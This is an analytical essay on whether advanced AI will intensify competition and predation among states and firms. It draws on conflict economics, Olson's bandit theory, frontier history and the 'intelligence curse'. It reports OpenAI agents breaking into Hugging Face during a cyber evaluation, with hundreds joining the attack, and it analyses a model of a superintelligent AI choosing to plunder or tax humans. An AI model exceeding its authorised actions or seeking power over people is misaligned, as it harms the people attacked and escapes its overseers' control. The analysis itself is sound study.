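# Will advanced AI intensify competition and predation among states and firms?

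## What competition and predation mean, and why AI might change them

Governments and companies compete with rivals, and sometimes they take what belongs to others, such as a neighbour's territory, a customer's money or a citizen's land. How much they do either depends on what they could gain and who can stop them. Political economists and scholars of international security have studied such choices for decades, mostly with armies, land and factories in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) adds a new factor because it may come to do much of the work, including police and military work, that powerful people now depend on others to do.

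Advanced AI could either intensify competition and predation or reduce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological progress into years or months. They think this could create enough material abundance to give everyone a life that today's billionaires would envy. Abundance on that scale should reduce predation, because people who can grow rich by investing have less reason to rob. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also count a seizure of power by whoever controls the most capable systems among the main dangers of the same period. A ruler who could produce almost everything without most of the population would have less need to share wealth with them, even though there would be more of it. States could also still compete for military advantage, since rivals cannot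 all have a lead over each other, however rich they become.

Officials and executives already expect AI to cause trouble. In July 2026 Semafor reported warnings from several countries that AI was fast becoming a driver of geopolitical instability. Leading Chinese researchers, for example, complained that faster decisions had "reduced the scope for diplomacy". These warnings are evidence of what influential people fear, but judging whether anyone's conduct has changed requires definitions of competition and predation.

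### The basic terms

Competition is rivalry for the same prize. The United States and the Soviet Union competed to put a man on the moon, and Airbus and Boeing compete for airlines' orders. Predation means taking value from others without their free consent, by force, threat, fraud or abuse of a dominant position. Iraq did this when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 and took over its oil fields. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo did it when they opened accounts that customers had not asked for and charged fees on some of them.

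In economics, rent is income above what it takes to keep a resource in use, and it usually comes from controlling something scarce. The Saudi state earns rent on oil that sells for far more than it costs to pump. A drug company earns rent on a patented pill that it would still make if the price were much lower. Earning rent is not in itself predation, and patent law deliberately allows the drug company to do it. But rent attracts predators, because whoever seizes the resource can often keep earning from it, as a state that captures an oil field can keep selling the oil. Chips, data centres and the best AI models are also scarce, and their owners may earn large rents from them.

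An elite is a person or group whose position gives them disproportionate influence over an organisation or a state. Examples include the generals who command the troops around a capital and a company founder whose special shares carry most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg's do at Meta. Elites make the decisions that newspapers attribute to "China" or "Google", and they can benefit from a contest that badly harms their country or its taxpayers.

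Competition can be productive or wasteful. Two laboratories racing to develop a vaccine produce something useful, but when two rival armies each add a division, both sides spend more and neither is closer to victory. A rough test is whether the spending would still be worthwhile if the rival disappeared. Many real cases are hard to classify. Semafor reported that after a Chinese developer announced a relatively powerful open-source model in 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading American AI companies, asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. The request alone doesn't show whether the lobbying is productive. A restriction would protect users if the models carry real security risks, but if they don't, it would protect the two companies' rents from a rival product, and the lobbying would be pure waste for everyone else.

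The definition of predation also needs a limit for states. Read literally, it covers every tax, since few people would pay if they had a choice. The consent that matters is to the rules rather than to each payment. Taxation and regulation are not predation when they follow general rules announced beforehand, treat people in the same position alike, let payers challenge them in court or through elections, and at least partly fund things the payers use. Passing a statute is not enough, because a parliament can vote to confiscate its opponents' farms.

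A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how hard it can be to distinguish competition from predation. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal recounts how the two clashed in late 2025 and early 2026 over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal reads the designation as an apparent attempt to punish Anthropic and intimidate other technology firms. If that is right, the Pentagon was using regulation as a threat, but it may instead have simply been declining a supplier it did not trust.

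Companies can also move from competition to predation. Charging a high price is trade if the customer can refuse it. But Segal warns that AI firms could cut weaker states off from data, models or compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models) during a dispute over taxes or content rules. If a country's hospitals and ministries relied on those models, this would be hard to distinguish from extortion.

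### What restrains the strong

The strong rob the weak less often than they could, partly because they need other people's work and support. A king who starves his peasants gets no harvest, and no ruler can police a country alone. AI would weaken this restraint only to the extent that machines could do the work of labourers, officials and soldiers.

The change could come quickly once machines are good enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a $100,000 humanoid robot that can replace a manual worker on $50,000 a year. It works almost around the clock, about five times the hours of a full-time employee, so it returns perhaps $250,000 a year before running costs and pays for itself in under six months. The calculation assumes the robot can do the job, so it shows how fast employers would switch once such robots exist, but not when that will be.

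Weaker parties can also restrain stronger ones by resisting or leaving. Workers strike or resign, citizens emigrate, and customers change suppliers. AI could weaken this restraint by making surveillance cheap and leaving customers few alternative suppliers, or strengthen it by giving small groups capable tools.

The distribution of AI suppliers currently favours the strong. Segal puts the American share of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available for training and running AI, at about 75% in May 2025, with China second at 15%. In 2024 the United States had forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three. A government that wants to leave an American supplier therefore has few alternatives. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that others can run and modify them, reduce that dependence somewhat, but running them still requires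 chips.

Wide access to AI lets weak actors resist predators, but it also lets a few of them become predators themselves. In a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the political scientist James Fearon identifies the main threat to national security as the prospect that individuals and small groups will acquire biological, chemical or radiological weapons with AI's help.

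The threat of retaliation by rivals also restrains predation, and nuclear deterrence is the extreme case. AI could weaken deterrence by making a disarming first strike or a reliable missile defence possible, or strengthen it by making retaliation cheaper and harder to stop. Fearon doubts that deterrence would be weakened even by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically and militarily important cognitive work at or above human level. An attacker would have to find and destroy a whole arsenal without having tested the plan in the real world, while the defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect systems from networks or find other means of delivery. MacAskill and Moorhouse take the possibility more seriously. If a nuclear-armed state did develop truly effective missile defence, it could strike first without fear of retaliation, and a leading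 power that expected others to develop such a defence might strike before they succeeded.

Fearon's argument is the stronger one for two well-prepared nuclear powers, since the attacker could lose several cities if a single part of its plan failed. His argument is much less reassuring for the many states without nuclear weapons. It also does not cover companies, which retaliate through lawsuits, price cuts and appeals to governments.

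### What would count as intensification

Alarming news can make any rivalry look fiercer, so the signs of intensifying competition should be chosen in advance. One sign is that a larger share of resources goes to winning instead of producing. Military budgets, lobbying, espionage, litigation and research that merely duplicates a rival's all count. The measure is a share because if an economy and its arms budget both double, the burden stays the same. But the share doesn't measure how much damage a conflict could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a nuclear war would be more destructive if a vastly larger world economy had built a thousand times more warheads.

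Another sign would be more forced transfers, such as annexed land, expropriated companies, ransoms, stolen trade secrets and concessions made under threat. These are harder to count than budgets because successful threats leave little evidence. If a government quietly drops a tax on digital services after a warning from its AI supplier, for example, statistics on expropriation won't include it.

The remaining sign is fewer or weaker agreements of restraint, from arms treaties to companies' promises about safety. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that traditional arms control fits AI badly because its civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often functionally identical. To verify anything, inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose instead that a "cartel" of leading states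 and companies make military systems recognisable, for instance through watermarks or distinct hardware. If they are right about inspection, two governments could both want restraint and still sign nothing, so the erosion of existing agreements is better evidence than the absence of new ones.

Signs of competition and predation need not increase together. Where deterrence works, arms spending may rise while seizures stay rare. An increase in either also wouldn't by itself show that AI was the cause, since the United States and China were competing over trade and territory in Asia long before recent advances in AI. A change that appears first where AI matters most, such as in chips or cyber operations, would be better evidence than a general worsening of relations.

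### AI in late 2026

The companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier developers, now use those models to build the next ones. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to a September report (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic put the share at under 1% in February. The company reported both figures itself and used its own models to make the ratings.

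METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has since spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees. It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This figure may be so much higher than 1.9 because people overrate their own gains, and because a researcher who finishes one task much faster still waits for experiments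 and colleagues.

The 1.9 figure relies on the company's own data and its own version of a capability index. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also cautioned that the speed-up might hold only for "well-specified tasks" and that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would take effect within twelve months. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

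Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, saying that the material could accelerate other AI developers. That reason may well be sound, but it means that rivalry already limits what the public can learn about the pace of AI. This bears directly on whether rivals could ever verify an agreement to slow down.

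AI agents can evidently break into real organisations without anyone ordering them to. The Indian Express refers to several high-profile hacks by autonomous AI agents earlier in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It is less clear how much a state or a criminal gang would gain from using such agents deliberately, because defenders can use AI too.

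*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) puts the total at $207 billion, up from $113 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald adds up the companies' guidance for the whole year to between $720 billion and $740 billion, most of it clearly intended for AI infrastructure.

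Even these firms can no longer pay for it all out of income. The Ukrainian site Finance.ua, citing the Financial Times, reports in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon fell from plus $36.4 billion to minus $45.2 billion in a year. Customers are buying some of what this spending builds, so it is not all waste. Business Standard reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% over the same year, to $30.7 billion in the quarter. The companies' accounts do not show how much of the rest they would have spent without rivals.

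Governments spend far less than the private sector on developing AI. Segal compares roughly $3.3 billion of American federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year with more than $109 billion of private investment in 2024. This comparison excludes military spending, but he also quotes researchers at OpenAI who in February 2026 thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country.

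## When taking pays more than trading

A state or company that grows richer can invest its new wealth in producing more, or spend it on taking from others and defending what it has. *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) examines how rivals make this choice. A simple version of its model shows how much of their wealth two rivals would waste on fighting, and what would reduce that waste.

### How much rivals waste

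Suppose that two equal sides each have resources R. Each spends F on fighting effort, which can mean weapons and guards but also spies, lawyers or lobbyists, and puts the remaining R − F into production. All the output goes into a common pool. The two sides then divide the pool according to how hard they fought, so that side 1 gets the share

F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest, or how much a small advantage in effort increases a side's share of the prize.

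Each side will increase F until one more unit of fighting gains it no more than it costs. When both sides fight equally hard, an extra unit raises a side's share of the pool by m/(4F). The pool is 2(R − F), so the extra unit gains m(R − F)/(2F). But that unit no longer goes into production, so the pool shrinks by one, and this side loses its half of that. Setting the gain equal to ½ gives m(R − F) = F, and therefore

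F/R = m/(1 + m)

| Decisiveness m | Share of the pool for a side that fights twice as hard | Share of resources both sides waste |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | one third |
| 1 | 67% | one half |
| 2 | 80% | two thirds |

If m is 1 and each side starts with 100, each spends 50 on fighting and gets half of the remaining 100. Each would have kept 100 if neither had fought. But neither can safely cut back alone, because if one side spent only 1, the other could spend 10 and take 91% of the remaining 189.

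The wasted share depends only on m, not on R. If AI made both sides ten times richer without changing m, they would still waste half of everything at m = 1. Each would have ten times as much left, but abundance alone would not make them less inclined to fight.

Real states and companies waste far less than half of what they have, mainly because much of their property is reasonably safe. If only a fifth of each side's output could be seized, the waste at m = 1 would fall from half to a tenth. AI could therefore intensify predation by making more things seizable, even if decisiveness stayed the same. For example, a thief can copy an AI model's parameters in hours but can't copy the skills of an experienced workforce.

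Whether mutual disarmament can last also depends on the formula for sharing the pool. It cannot last in the version above, because a side that spends nothing loses everything to a rival that spends a little. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Hirshleifer compared this with a version in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. A tiny effort then wins only a tiny advantage, and if that advantage is small enough, neither side will spend anything. This version fits countries that leave a border almost unguarded because a few extra soldiers would gain them little.

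AI could raise m because software is easy to copy. A team that finds a flaw in a widely used operating system can exploit it on millions of computers at once, so a slight lead may bring a large advantage. But AI could also lower m, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and open-weight models give the weaker side tools that are nearly as good. Decoys and hidden weapons, which Fearon expects to preserve nuclear deterrence, also keep m low, because an attacker who spends twice as much still cannot destroy the whole arsenal. My guess, which most people who have thought about cyber attacks share, is that decisiveness should rise most where a single discovery can settle the contest and least where the winner has to occupy territory.

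 Nobody can say how much until someone estimates m for such contests.

Higher decisiveness need not mean more wars, either. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) uses the wars themselves to judge whether attackers or defenders had the advantage, treating short wars with decisive battles between equals as a sign that attackers did. By that test, European attackers were weaker between 1648 and 1789 than in the following century, yet wars were more frequent and, on average, bloodier in the earlier period. The comparison shows that Hirshleifer's F should not be read as a forecast of battles, since rivals can spend heavily on arms they never use. It does not show that decisive weapons keep the peace, because many other things changed between the two periods.

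### Why the weaker side often fights harder

Hirshleifer argued that poorer contenders often improve their position in a conflict, even though the richer side might be expected to win almost everything. It is rational for the poorer side to devote a larger share of its resources to the conflict, because it has little output of its own to lose and much of its rival's to win. He called this the paradox of power. North Vietnam, for instance, committed a far larger share of its resources to the Vietnam War than the United States did. Hirshleifer also used the paradox to explain why politics often redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

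Suppose one side has 400 and the other 100, with m at 1. The poorer side does best by spending all 100 on fighting, while the richer side spends about 124. They divide the remaining 276, with about 153 going to the richer side and 124 to the poorer. The poorer side ends up with more than it started with, and the richer side now has about 1.2 times as much as the poorer, down from four times.

The paradox depends on low decisiveness. With the same resources and m at 4, the richer side spends about 153 on fighting and ends up with 209, while the poorer side ends up with only 38. The richer side's lead has grown from four times to about five and a half. Hirshleifer found that the richer side increases its lead only when conflict is decisive enough. If AI raises m, small states and companies would lose much of the protection they now get from fighting harder.

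AI could also weaken that protection more directly. Weak parties often make up for a lack of money with people who will work longer hours or risk their lives. If machines do most of the fighting, how hard each side can fight will depend more on chips and electricity, which richer parties can buy more of.

### Why a bandit might stop plundering

Hirshleifer's rivals can both fight back. When one side is too strong for the other to resist, how much it takes depends on its own interests. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1993 why the stronger side might hold back. A roving bandit takes everything he finds, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and expects to stay, gets more over time by taking part of each harvest, since farmers who can keep the rest will plant again. He also has a reason to keep other bandits out and to build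 useful things such as roads. If he takes half of all income, he profits from any road that adds more than twice its cost to local output.

In 1996 Olson and Martin McGuire worked out how a ruler's restraint depends on his stake in the economy, which they called an encompassing interest. Suppose each percentage point of tax reduces output by 1% of its untaxed level. A ruler who lives only on taxes would set the rate at 50%, where revenue is highest, even though this halves output. If the ruling group also earned a quarter of the country's private income, it would lose more from the fall in output and would prefer a rate of 33%. If it earned half, it would not tax the others for its own benefit, because its loss of private income would cancel the gain in revenue.

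A ruler can lose this interest without becoming crueller. A ruler who lives on oil revenue has less reason to care whether farmers and shopkeepers prosper, and the same might be true of one who owned productive machines.

### Stealing or taxing

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) applies this reasoning to an AI that is far stronger than humans and gives no weight to their welfare. In the paper's example, the AI needs zinc, which humans own, and can either buy or steal it.

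Thompson first supposes that humans can still punish the AI. They will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft does, so the threat deters large thefts better than small ones. The same problem arises with companies. A bank that wrongly takes two dollars from each of a million customers has little to fear from any one of them, since nobody goes to court over two dollars. AI might help these customers by making legal work cheap enough for small claims.

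He then removes the possibility of punishment and of escape. In this version the AI never trades, because it can always get more by taking. It still has to choose between plundering everything now and taxing people every year. Let S be the one-off haul from plunder, T the yearly tax, and s the smaller yearly take after plunder, when people have lost the means or the will to produce much. The discount factor δ is what one unit of next year's income is worth today. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), while plunder is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI taxes if

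δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s)

If S is 10, s is 1 and T is 4, the threshold is 0.67. An AI that valued next year's income at 90% of this year's would tax, since taxing would be worth 40 and plundering only 19. If T falls to 2, the threshold rises to 0.89. The same AI would still tax, but taxing would now be worth only 20, against 19 for plundering. So the AI has less reason for restraint as the victims' future output becomes less important, even if their land and savings are worth as much as ever.

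Thompson's model is about an AI, and applying it to governments and companies extends it. The inequality holds for anyone who can take without being punished, and it is easier to interpret using interest rates. Thresholds of 0.67 and 0.89 correspond to discount rates of 50% and 12.5% a year. Hardly any company discounts the future at 50%, but many have investors who expect a 15% annual return. If such a company could plunder its customers without being punished, it would tax them when T was 4 and plunder them when T was 2.

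The people in charge may also be less patient than is best for the organisation they run. A dictator who has a 20% chance of losing power each year values next year's revenue at no more than 0.8 of this year's. An expected decline in the victims' output has the same effect as impatience. If a ruler has a discount factor of 0.9 but expects machines to reduce what his subjects produce by 30% a year, each year's tax is worth only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 of the last. That is below the threshold even when T starts at 4, so he would do better to plunder now. This may be the model's most worrying implication for a period of rapid automation, because the ruler is tempted to plunder before his subjects have become unproductive.

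### The three conditions for the worst case

According to Thompson, the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI is impatient. Exit helps because people can move part of their production to a rival that takes less. If the AI in his model is patient enough, it then skims a little instead of stealing. States have the same reason not to overtax people and firms that can emigrate. Exit gives less protection to countries that buy AI services, because they have so few suppliers.

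Thompson thinks an AI would probably be patient, because software has no natural lifespan. But an AI that could last for centuries might still expect its developers to replace it next year, and would then have little reason to preserve a tax base. The same is true of a company that expects a competitor to overtake it. Some safety researchers propose giving AI systems short time horizons to make them less inclined to seek power, but Thompson points out that such a system would be more likely to plunder if it became powerful anyway.

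Even an AI with only one opportunity to take might not plunder. Thompson draws here on Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007), which he describes as a model of banditry in late precolonial west central Africa. People who expect robbery can produce only enough to live on, which leaves a bandit with almost nothing to steal. To get more, he has to pay them in advance for goods they have yet to produce, which they then owe him. Thompson's AI would do the same if it were patient enough to wait for delivery. This works only if the stronger party wants something that the weaker one has yet to produce, so it would not protect a country whose attacker wanted its land.

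Avoiding the worst case is also a low standard. Taxation in the model is still theft, and people get nothing in return. Thompson accepts that enslavement fits his argument too, since a patient owner would feed, treat and educate slaves if that raised their output. His model gives good reasons to doubt that a strong AI would destroy a productive population, but no reason to expect that the population would be free.

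### Does comparative advantage protect the weak?

The argument for restraint assumes that humans would still produce something worth taxing. Thompson defends this assumption with comparative advantage, the theory that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either refine ten tonnes of zinc or do design work worth $1,000, while a person can refine one tonne. Each tonne the machine refines costs its owner $100 in lost design work, so the owner gains by paying a person anything less than $100 a tonne to refine zinc instead.

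The example works because machines are scarce. If the owner could run another machine for $5 an hour, refining a tonne would cost 50 cents, and nobody would pay a person more than 50 cents an hour to do it. The person would still have a comparative advantage in zinc but could not live on the wage. Chips are scarce enough now to support Thompson's argument, but the technology companies' investment boom could make them less scarce.

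Workers also use land, food and energy that the stronger party might prefer to use for something else. Horses could still pull carts and ploughs after tractors arrived, and in that sense they kept a comparative advantage. But farmers got rid of most of them because the horses cost more to keep than their work was worth.

A more basic objection is that comparative advantage is a reason to trade rather than not trade, but a predator is choosing between trading and taking. Suppose an owner of machines could earn 5 a year by seizing a zinc mine, but only 4 by taxing the miners. Then s would be greater than T, the threshold in Thompson's inequality would be above 1, and no amount of patience would make taxing the better choice. Comparative advantage is a good reason to expect trade between parties who respect each other's property, but it does little to explain why the stronger party would respect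 the weaker party's property.

### When force became cheaper: the American frontier

European settlers and Native Americans traded with each other for centuries, and the settlers eventually took most of the land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) asked why the two sides moved from negotiation towards war. According to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*, they argued that the choice depended on how burdensome fighting was compared with negotiating. A large standing army made fighting much less burdensome for settlers, who had previously mostly had to fight for land themselves or rely on local militias.

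An army could have this effect even if it did not make war cheaper for the country as a whole. Suppose that a war costs $3 million and wins land worth $1 million for 10,000 settlers. If the settlers pay for the war, each gains $100 and pays $300, so they would rather negotiate. If ten million taxpayers pay, each settler still gains $100 but pays only 30 cents. The other taxpayers lose 30 cents each, which is hardly enough to be worth protesting. Anderson also argued that a standing army created officers and officials whose careers and budgets benefited from war.

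The timing fits fairly well. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* quotes a New York Times summary of the economists' findings, which says that treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, battles soared and treaties ceased. Birzer (2017), in *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*, reports a regression from Anderson's later book that associates the Mexican War of 1846–48 with almost 11 more battles a year and the Civil War with about 25 more.

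But the Mexican War brought the United States an enormous new territory as well as a larger army, and other peoples already lived there. Friedman (2014) describes how expanding settlement led to conflict with the Cheyennes, Comanches and many smaller tribes by the middle of the century. A regression that tests for a jump in battles after the war cannot easily separate the effect of the larger army from that of the larger frontier. Anderson and McChesney's own theory suggests that battles may also have increased because negotiation was harder with the Plains tribes, who followed the bison and had less clearly defined land rights than farming tribes in the East.

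The change may also have begun too early for the army to explain all of it. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the article, treaties were frequent and battles rare only until about 1830. The government removed the Cherokees from the Southeast in the 1830s, before the Mexican War, and spent the equivalent of 3% of America's 1830 GDP doing so.

Counting treaties as trade is also misleading if the land was sold under threat. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military superiority to reduce the prices it paid for Native American land. A sale under threat is predation even without fighting, and a count of battles misses it. A very strong army might even reduce the number of battles, because the weaker side would give in sooner. The evidence is therefore better at showing that cheaper force led to more open warfare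 than at measuring how much was taken.

*Trade or raid* (Candela and Geloso, 2020) describes how French settlers in Acadia, around the Bay of Fundy, lived peacefully beside the Mi'kmaq for more than a century. The French state gave the settlers almost no military help, so they would have had to fight and pay for any war themselves, and both peoples made decisions by consensus. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent a regiment of 1,200 men in 1665, when the colony had only 3,215 settlers. The regiment campaigned against the Mohawks at the expense of the whole empire. The Acadians became victims of a similar arrangement in 1755, when Massachusetts pushed for their deportation and London ended up paying for it despite having explicitly disapproved.

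Acadia is a single small case, and its settlers needed less Mi'kmaq land because they farmed largely on tidal marshes they had drained. But the comparison with other colonies is also evidence against relying on comparative advantage to keep the peace. A note in *Trade or raid* (2020) observes that settlers and natives fought in Quebec, New England and New York even though the fur trade there was much larger than in Acadia. Profitable trade did not prevent war where settlers wanted land and could get others to pay for the soldiers.

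A capable state did not always lead to more violence, either. Canada before 1867 had fewer and less intense conflicts than the United States, and Candela and Geloso suggest that British control may have helped. Britain both set policy and paid for the troops, and it wanted Native American allies in case of war with the United States. Armies of autonomous weapons could remove both restraints. The government would need fewer allies and risk fewer of its citizens' lives, while taxpayers would still bear most of the cost.

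## Whether governments still need their people

A government whose machines could work and fight would need less from both its allies and its citizens. Today almost every government depends on its people for taxes, labour and soldiers. People can withhold all of these, so rulers have practical reasons to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. One such reason is the ruler's stake in their output, which Olson called an encompassing interest. AI could remove all three needs, and governments might then treat their people worse even as their countries grew richer.

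### Why AI might make people dispensable

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this danger the intelligence curse, after the resource curse, the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to leave most of their citizens poor and with little say in government.

Drago and Laine argue that advanced AI would weaken the reasons states and companies have for investing in people. A government that builds good schools recovers some of the money in tax when former pupils earn more. A software company pays high salaries because its engineers could leave for a competitor. If AI does the same work more cheaply, governments and companies will earn most of their income from AI and from the land, energy and chips it uses. Spending on schools would then bring no financial return, and a government that kept it up could fall behind rivals that spent the money on AI. People could not easily object,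 because no employer fears a strike by workers it does not need. Drago and Laine expect this effect to be stronger than the resource curse in oil states, because an oil state still needs people to run its wells, ministries and army, and has to plan for the day the oil runs out.

The argument moves too quickly from saying that governments would get no financial return on their people to saying that they would stop spending on them. In the 2025 fiscal year the American government spent $2.6 trillion on Social Security and Medicare, its pension and health programmes mainly for older people, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2025). That was 37% of all federal spending and about three times what the military received. Most of the recipients have retired and will never repay the money in taxes. But they vote, and younger voters expect to grow old. Drago and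 Laine accept that governments also look after people who can affect who holds power. Whether governments would keep spending on their people therefore depends largely on whether people could keep their political power after losing their economic value.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would gradually lose their influence over governments. In their account, governments serve people partly because people vote and protest, and partly because governments run on human work. The importance of this work is easy to overlook because no government has ever done without it. Today, a president who wants to ignore an election result needs officials and police officers to cooperate.

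Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken governments' dependence on their people in taxation, security and law. A government that lived on AI profits would have less reason to foster human skills. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but machines that replaced them might obey. Laws that AI systems drafted and interpreted could become too complex for citizens to use without AI. Governments would still adopt such systems because they would cut costs and rival states would be adopting them. Citizens could lose influence without anyone planning a coup. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what existing laws meant.

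The historical premise is plausible but too simple. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies whose investment in education helped turn them into democracies after two generations. But they also cite Agustina Paglayan, who found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary schools after civil wars to teach obedience, which means these rulers invested in their people at least partly out of fear.

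Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment either. Migrants make up nearly nine tenths of Qatar's population and do most of its work, yet they have far fewer rights than citizens, whose labour the country needs much less. Employers can easily replace any one migrant, and migrants cannot vote.

### How much revenue comes from work

The US federal government gets roughly two thirds of its revenue from taxing work. CBO's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026) reports that employers withheld $2,506 billion in income and payroll taxes from October 2025 to May 2026, which is 69% of the $3,655 billion in total receipts. This share is approximate because it includes some money that the government later refunds and leaves out most of what self-employed people pay. In the Joint Economic Committee's *June 2026 Fiscal Update* (2026), individual income and social insurance taxes add up to 86% of receipts from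 October to June, but individual income tax also covers dividends and capital gains.

BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to US$1.99 trillion* (2026) reports receipts of $5.40 trillion for the whole fiscal year, which ended on 30 September. If the 69% share held all year, about $3.70 trillion came from work. Customs duties and minor taxes probably brought in about $0.35 trillion, which leaves about $1.35 trillion from capital.

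Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American income at about 60%. If AI halved that share to 30%, while total income and the average tax rate on each kind of income stayed the same, capital's share would rise from 40% to 70%. Revenue from taxes on capital would therefore rise by three quarters. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the additional profits went untaxed.

| Trillions of dollars | Fiscal 2026 | Labour share halves | Labour share halves, extra profits escape tax |
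|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on work | 3.70 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Taxes on capital | 1.35 | 2.36 | 1.35 |
| Customs and other | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Total | 5.40 | 4.56 | 3.55 |
| Work's share of the total | 69% | 41% | 52% |

Revenue would fall by 16% if the government taxed the extra profits as it taxes capital now, and by 34% if it could not tax them. With spending unchanged, the deficit would rise from $2.0 trillion to $2.8 trillion in the first case and $3.8 trillion in the second. The loss could be larger than 16%, because workers on lower wages pay lower rates and investors pay no tax on rising share prices until they sell.

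Growth could repair the budget fairly easily. If the economy were 18% larger, revenue in the middle column would return to $5.40 trillion without any change in tax rates, but work would still supply only 41% of it. A government could therefore avoid a fiscal crisis and still depend much less on its workers than before.

Could it raise taxes on wages instead? Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that labour taxes can raise as a share of GDP:

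(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income, and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, halving labour's share from 60% to 30% reduces the maximum revenue from taxing labour from 38% of GDP to 23%. Federal receipts were 17.3% of GDP in fiscal 2025, so taxes on wages alone could in theory still fund the current federal government. But the government would have to take well over half of people's wages while those wages were falling, and it would surely tax AI profits first.

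AI companies can avoid some taxes by assigning ownership of their software to affiliates in low-tax countries. Irwin and colleagues therefore propose taxing the use of AI through its tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. With a 10% token tax, a company that charged a customer a dollar for tokens would owe ten cents. The cloud provider that runs the model would check and report the token count. Governments would collect the tax where customers use the model, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive some revenue.

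The proposal has large gaps. Irwin and colleagues list people who run models on their own machines as an unsolved problem. They would also exempt businesses that use AI to make other products, to avoid discouraging investment. The exemption makes sense where a sales tax later applies to the finished product, but the United States has no national sales tax. A token tax there would miss much of the work that AI took over from employees.

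Governments can tax AI income, which is a fair objection to the gloomiest forecasts. They have already taxed things that are harder to tax than data centres. But taxing AI successfully would fulfil the main premise of the intelligence curse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if governments taxed AI and supported their citizens with the proceeds, citizens would depend on the state while the state no longer depended on them. Taxing what people buy would not make the state depend on them again, because it would only be taking back part of what it had given them.

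Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such taxes before they lose all incentive to care for their citizens. A government that had stopped caring would still want the revenue but might not share it, so the rules most worth settling early are those on who receives the money. Even those rules may not last. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help balance the budget, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could.

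### What oil states show

Oil gives governments an income that depends little on their citizens, so oil states are the closest thing to a test of the argument. In the best-known study, published in 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic five years later, even after he allowed for differences in income, religion and earlier levels of democracy. He suggested that oil money let rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces.

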